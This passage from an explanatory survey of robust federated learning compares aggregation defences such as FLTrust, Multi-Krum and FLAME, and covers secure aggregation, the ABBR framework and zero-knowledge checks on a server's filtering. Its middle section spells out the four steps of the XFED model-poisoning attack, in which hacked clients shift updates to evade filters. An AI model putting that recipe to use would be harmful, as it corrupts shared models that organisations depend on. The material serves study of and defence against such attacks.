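| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 46.3% |

When clients had similar data, the four filters (SignGuard, DnC, FLAME and Multi-Krum) were 10 to 18 points more accurate than plain averaging. On non-IID data with one training step, SignGuard and Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging, and DnC and FLAME did about as well as it. This was partly because some defences filtered so strictly that they learned slowly on non-IID data, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for them.

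With several training steps, which is closer to normal practice, all four filters again clearly beat plain averaging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that longer training evens out small differences between updates and makes large ones easier to see. They conclude that there are almost no robust defences for non-IID data. This seems too pessimistic for the longer training on CIFAR-10. The MNIST results support it better: with several steps, DnC fell from 97.6% on IID data to 74.5% on non-IID data, and FLAME fell from 85.9% to 70.9%.

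The last column weakens the case for relying on a length limit alone. On average, the limit reduced the success rate of targeted attacks by only about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST, whereas Multi-Krum reduced it by 49 and 44. But even one attacker would have made up far more than 0.01% of these simulated groups, so the result applies to small groups and not to training across phones.

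Crude attacks were among the most harmful. Averaged over all defences on CIFAR-10, random noise lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, while A Little Is Enough lowered it only to 70.1% and Min-Max to 65.7%. This supports the argument that a filter is useful even if it stops only obvious outliers. A Little Is Enough did so little damage partly because its formula, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, gave too small a shift on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the same attack did more damage than random noise.

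They also varied the number of malicious clients on MNIST from five to 24 out of 50. The effect of adding attackers depended on the defence. Under three strong untargeted attacks, average accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only about 1% with DnC and FLTrust.

### Attackers who don't communicate

Attacks such as Min-Max require malicious clients to share information and agree on an update. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, argue that coordinating thousands of hacked phones is difficult and easy to detect, and ask whether attackers can succeed without it. They imagine malware that infects many phones and then works on each one independently. In XFED, each malicious client does the following:

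1. It trains on its own data as an honest client would, which gives a model $\phi$.
2. It looks at how much each parameter of the shared model changed between past rounds, and computes the median and the MAD of those changes.
3. It adds four times the MAD to the median for each parameter. The length of the resulting vector, $\mu$, is the size of the malicious shift.
4. It sends the shifted model
$$\phi_m = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert} .$$

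The attacker doesn't know the server's rule or see any other client's update. It estimates the accepted range much as a filter based on the MAD would, but from past models instead of clients' updates.

If $\phi$ is the whole model, as Mouri and colleagues define it, the shift moves every parameter towards zero. Clients start each round from the same shared model, so all the attackers would push in nearly the same direction without coordinating. The direction would also change little from round to round. This could explain why the attack works so well, since a constant direction also made PoisonedFL effective.

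The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost when 20% of clients were malicious. The MNIST test had organisations as clients. The EMNIST test simulated 50,000 devices, and the server picked 500 of them per round. The Min-Max attackers could see the updates that all the malicious clients would have sent if they were honest.

| Rule | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, Min-Max | EMNIST, XFED | EMNIST, Min-Max |
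|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 17.7 | 60.9 | 41.9 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 64.5 | 49.7 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

SignGuard and FLAME gave almost no protection against XFED, although the attackers knew nothing about either defence. Mouri and colleagues report that controlling 5% of clients was enough to break both on MNIST. Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median limited the damage much better. FLTrust did best overall, but it needs the server's data to be representative. When Mouri and colleagues made the mix of classes in those data more uneven, accuracy on Purchase fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

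XFED is good evidence that an attack needs little knowledge of other clients. It is weaker evidence about attacks from phones, because each attacker needs to see how the shared model changes from one round to the next. Mouri and colleagues assume that the server sends every new model to every client, but in a real system a phone usually receives the model only when the server selects it, which would happen about once in 100 rounds in the EMNIST test.

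Mouri and colleagues dispute the claim by Shejwalkar and colleagues, in *Back to the Drawing Board*, that plain averaging is enough in practice. But the smallest share of attackers Mouri and colleagues tested was 1%, which is 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for harmful updates, so the two sets of experiments don't contradict each other. The two groups disagree about whether malware could infect so many clients. Mouri and colleagues point to real malware such as Joker, which spread through Android apps, but don't estimate what share of a federated system's clients it could reach. An attacker using XFED wouldn't need to coordinate the hacked phones but would still have to hack them.

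### When the server can't see individual updates

All these filters require access to each client's update, which is a privacy risk because whoever runs the server can sometimes infer or even reconstruct a client's training data from its update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

One way to do this uses two servers. Suppose three clients want to add the numbers 3, 5 and −1 without revealing them. Each splits its number into two random parts and sends one part to each server:

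| Client's number | Part for server A | Part for server B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 5 | −4 | 9 |
| −1 | 7 | −8 |
| Sum: 7 | 13 | −6 |

Each server adds up the parts it received, and the two totals sum to 7. Neither server learns any client's number as long as they don't share the individual parts. But if the third client sends 1,000 instead of −1, the combined total becomes 1,008, and the servers can't tell which client was responsible. Secure aggregation therefore hides attackers' updates from the filter as well as honest clients' updates from the server.

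The servers can still compute a filter on the hidden numbers, but this takes a lot of communication. They can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages for each multiplication or comparison. Calculating the distance between two updates takes about one multiplication per parameter, and finding a median takes many comparisons.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* that an earlier private version of FLAME took the servers 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, to run one round with 32 clients and ResNet-18, a common image network. At that speed, 500 rounds would take 86 days.

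The ABBR framework shortens the updates before comparing them. Both servers generate the same random matrix and multiply their parts of every update by it, which needs no communication because the matrix isn't secret. This reduces each update to a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between updates. The servers compute the filter on these short lists, then average the full updates of the accepted clients. With $n$ clients and $d$ parameters, the number of hidden multiplications grows with $n^2\log n$ instead of $n^2 d$, so the size of the model no longer matters for this step.

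The shortened distances are only approximate, so a malicious update near the cut-off can be accepted. ABBR therefore also limits the length of accepted updates. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report that it runs significantly faster than earlier private filters and is nearly as robust. It assumes that both servers follow the protocol and don't work together. This may be easier to arrange for a group of hospitals than for a single company, which would have to find an independent partner.

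A median and standard-deviation filter should suit this approach fairly well. With 32 clients, it needs only 32 distances to a reference, whereas FLAME and Multi-Krum need 496 distances between pairs. It also needs just one median per round, whereas the coordinate-wise median needs one for every parameter. The servers can even avoid division and square roots by checking whether

$$(x_i - m)^2 > \lambda^2 s^2 .$$

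But repeated passes, as in AFA, would multiply the cost. They would also reveal more if the servers learned which clients each pass removed.

A length limit is simpler still, because it applies to each update separately. Each client can prove that its update is short enough without revealing the update. According to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), *RiseFL* uses such proofs to check individual updates. Other designs that combine privacy with robust aggregation include *Giskard* (2026) and *PRoVeFL* (2026).

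### Checking that the server applied the filter

Hiding updates protects clients from a curious server but not from a dishonest one, which could leave out a competitor's update and claim the filter rejected it. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a system that lets clients and outside auditors check the server's work. It hides each client's updates from the auditors and the other clients, but the server still sees every update, so the system isn't a form of secure aggregation.

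Each client first publishes a commitment, which fixes the contents of its update without revealing them. The server compares each update with the sum of all updates by cosine similarity, removes those below a threshold and averages the rest, giving more weight to those with higher similarity. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did all this correctly but reveals nothing else about the updates.

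The need for a proof affects the choice of filter. Proving that a number exceeds a fixed threshold takes fairly little computation, but proving that a number is the median requires a proof about sorting. The basic version therefore uses a fixed threshold and loses the main advantage of a median and standard-deviation filter, which is that its limits adapt to each round. Lesaignoux and colleagues also describe versions with adjustable thresholds, which take more computation to verify.

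In tests, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points on average under several attacks. The server could produce the proofs and auditors could check them within minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a few hospitals that train one round per hour, but it would be slow for a system that runs thousands of rounds.

The proof also hides which clients the server excluded and how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn the threshold, but a hospital with unusual patients also can't tell from the proof whether the server used its update. The hospital can only check that the server applied the same rule to everyone.
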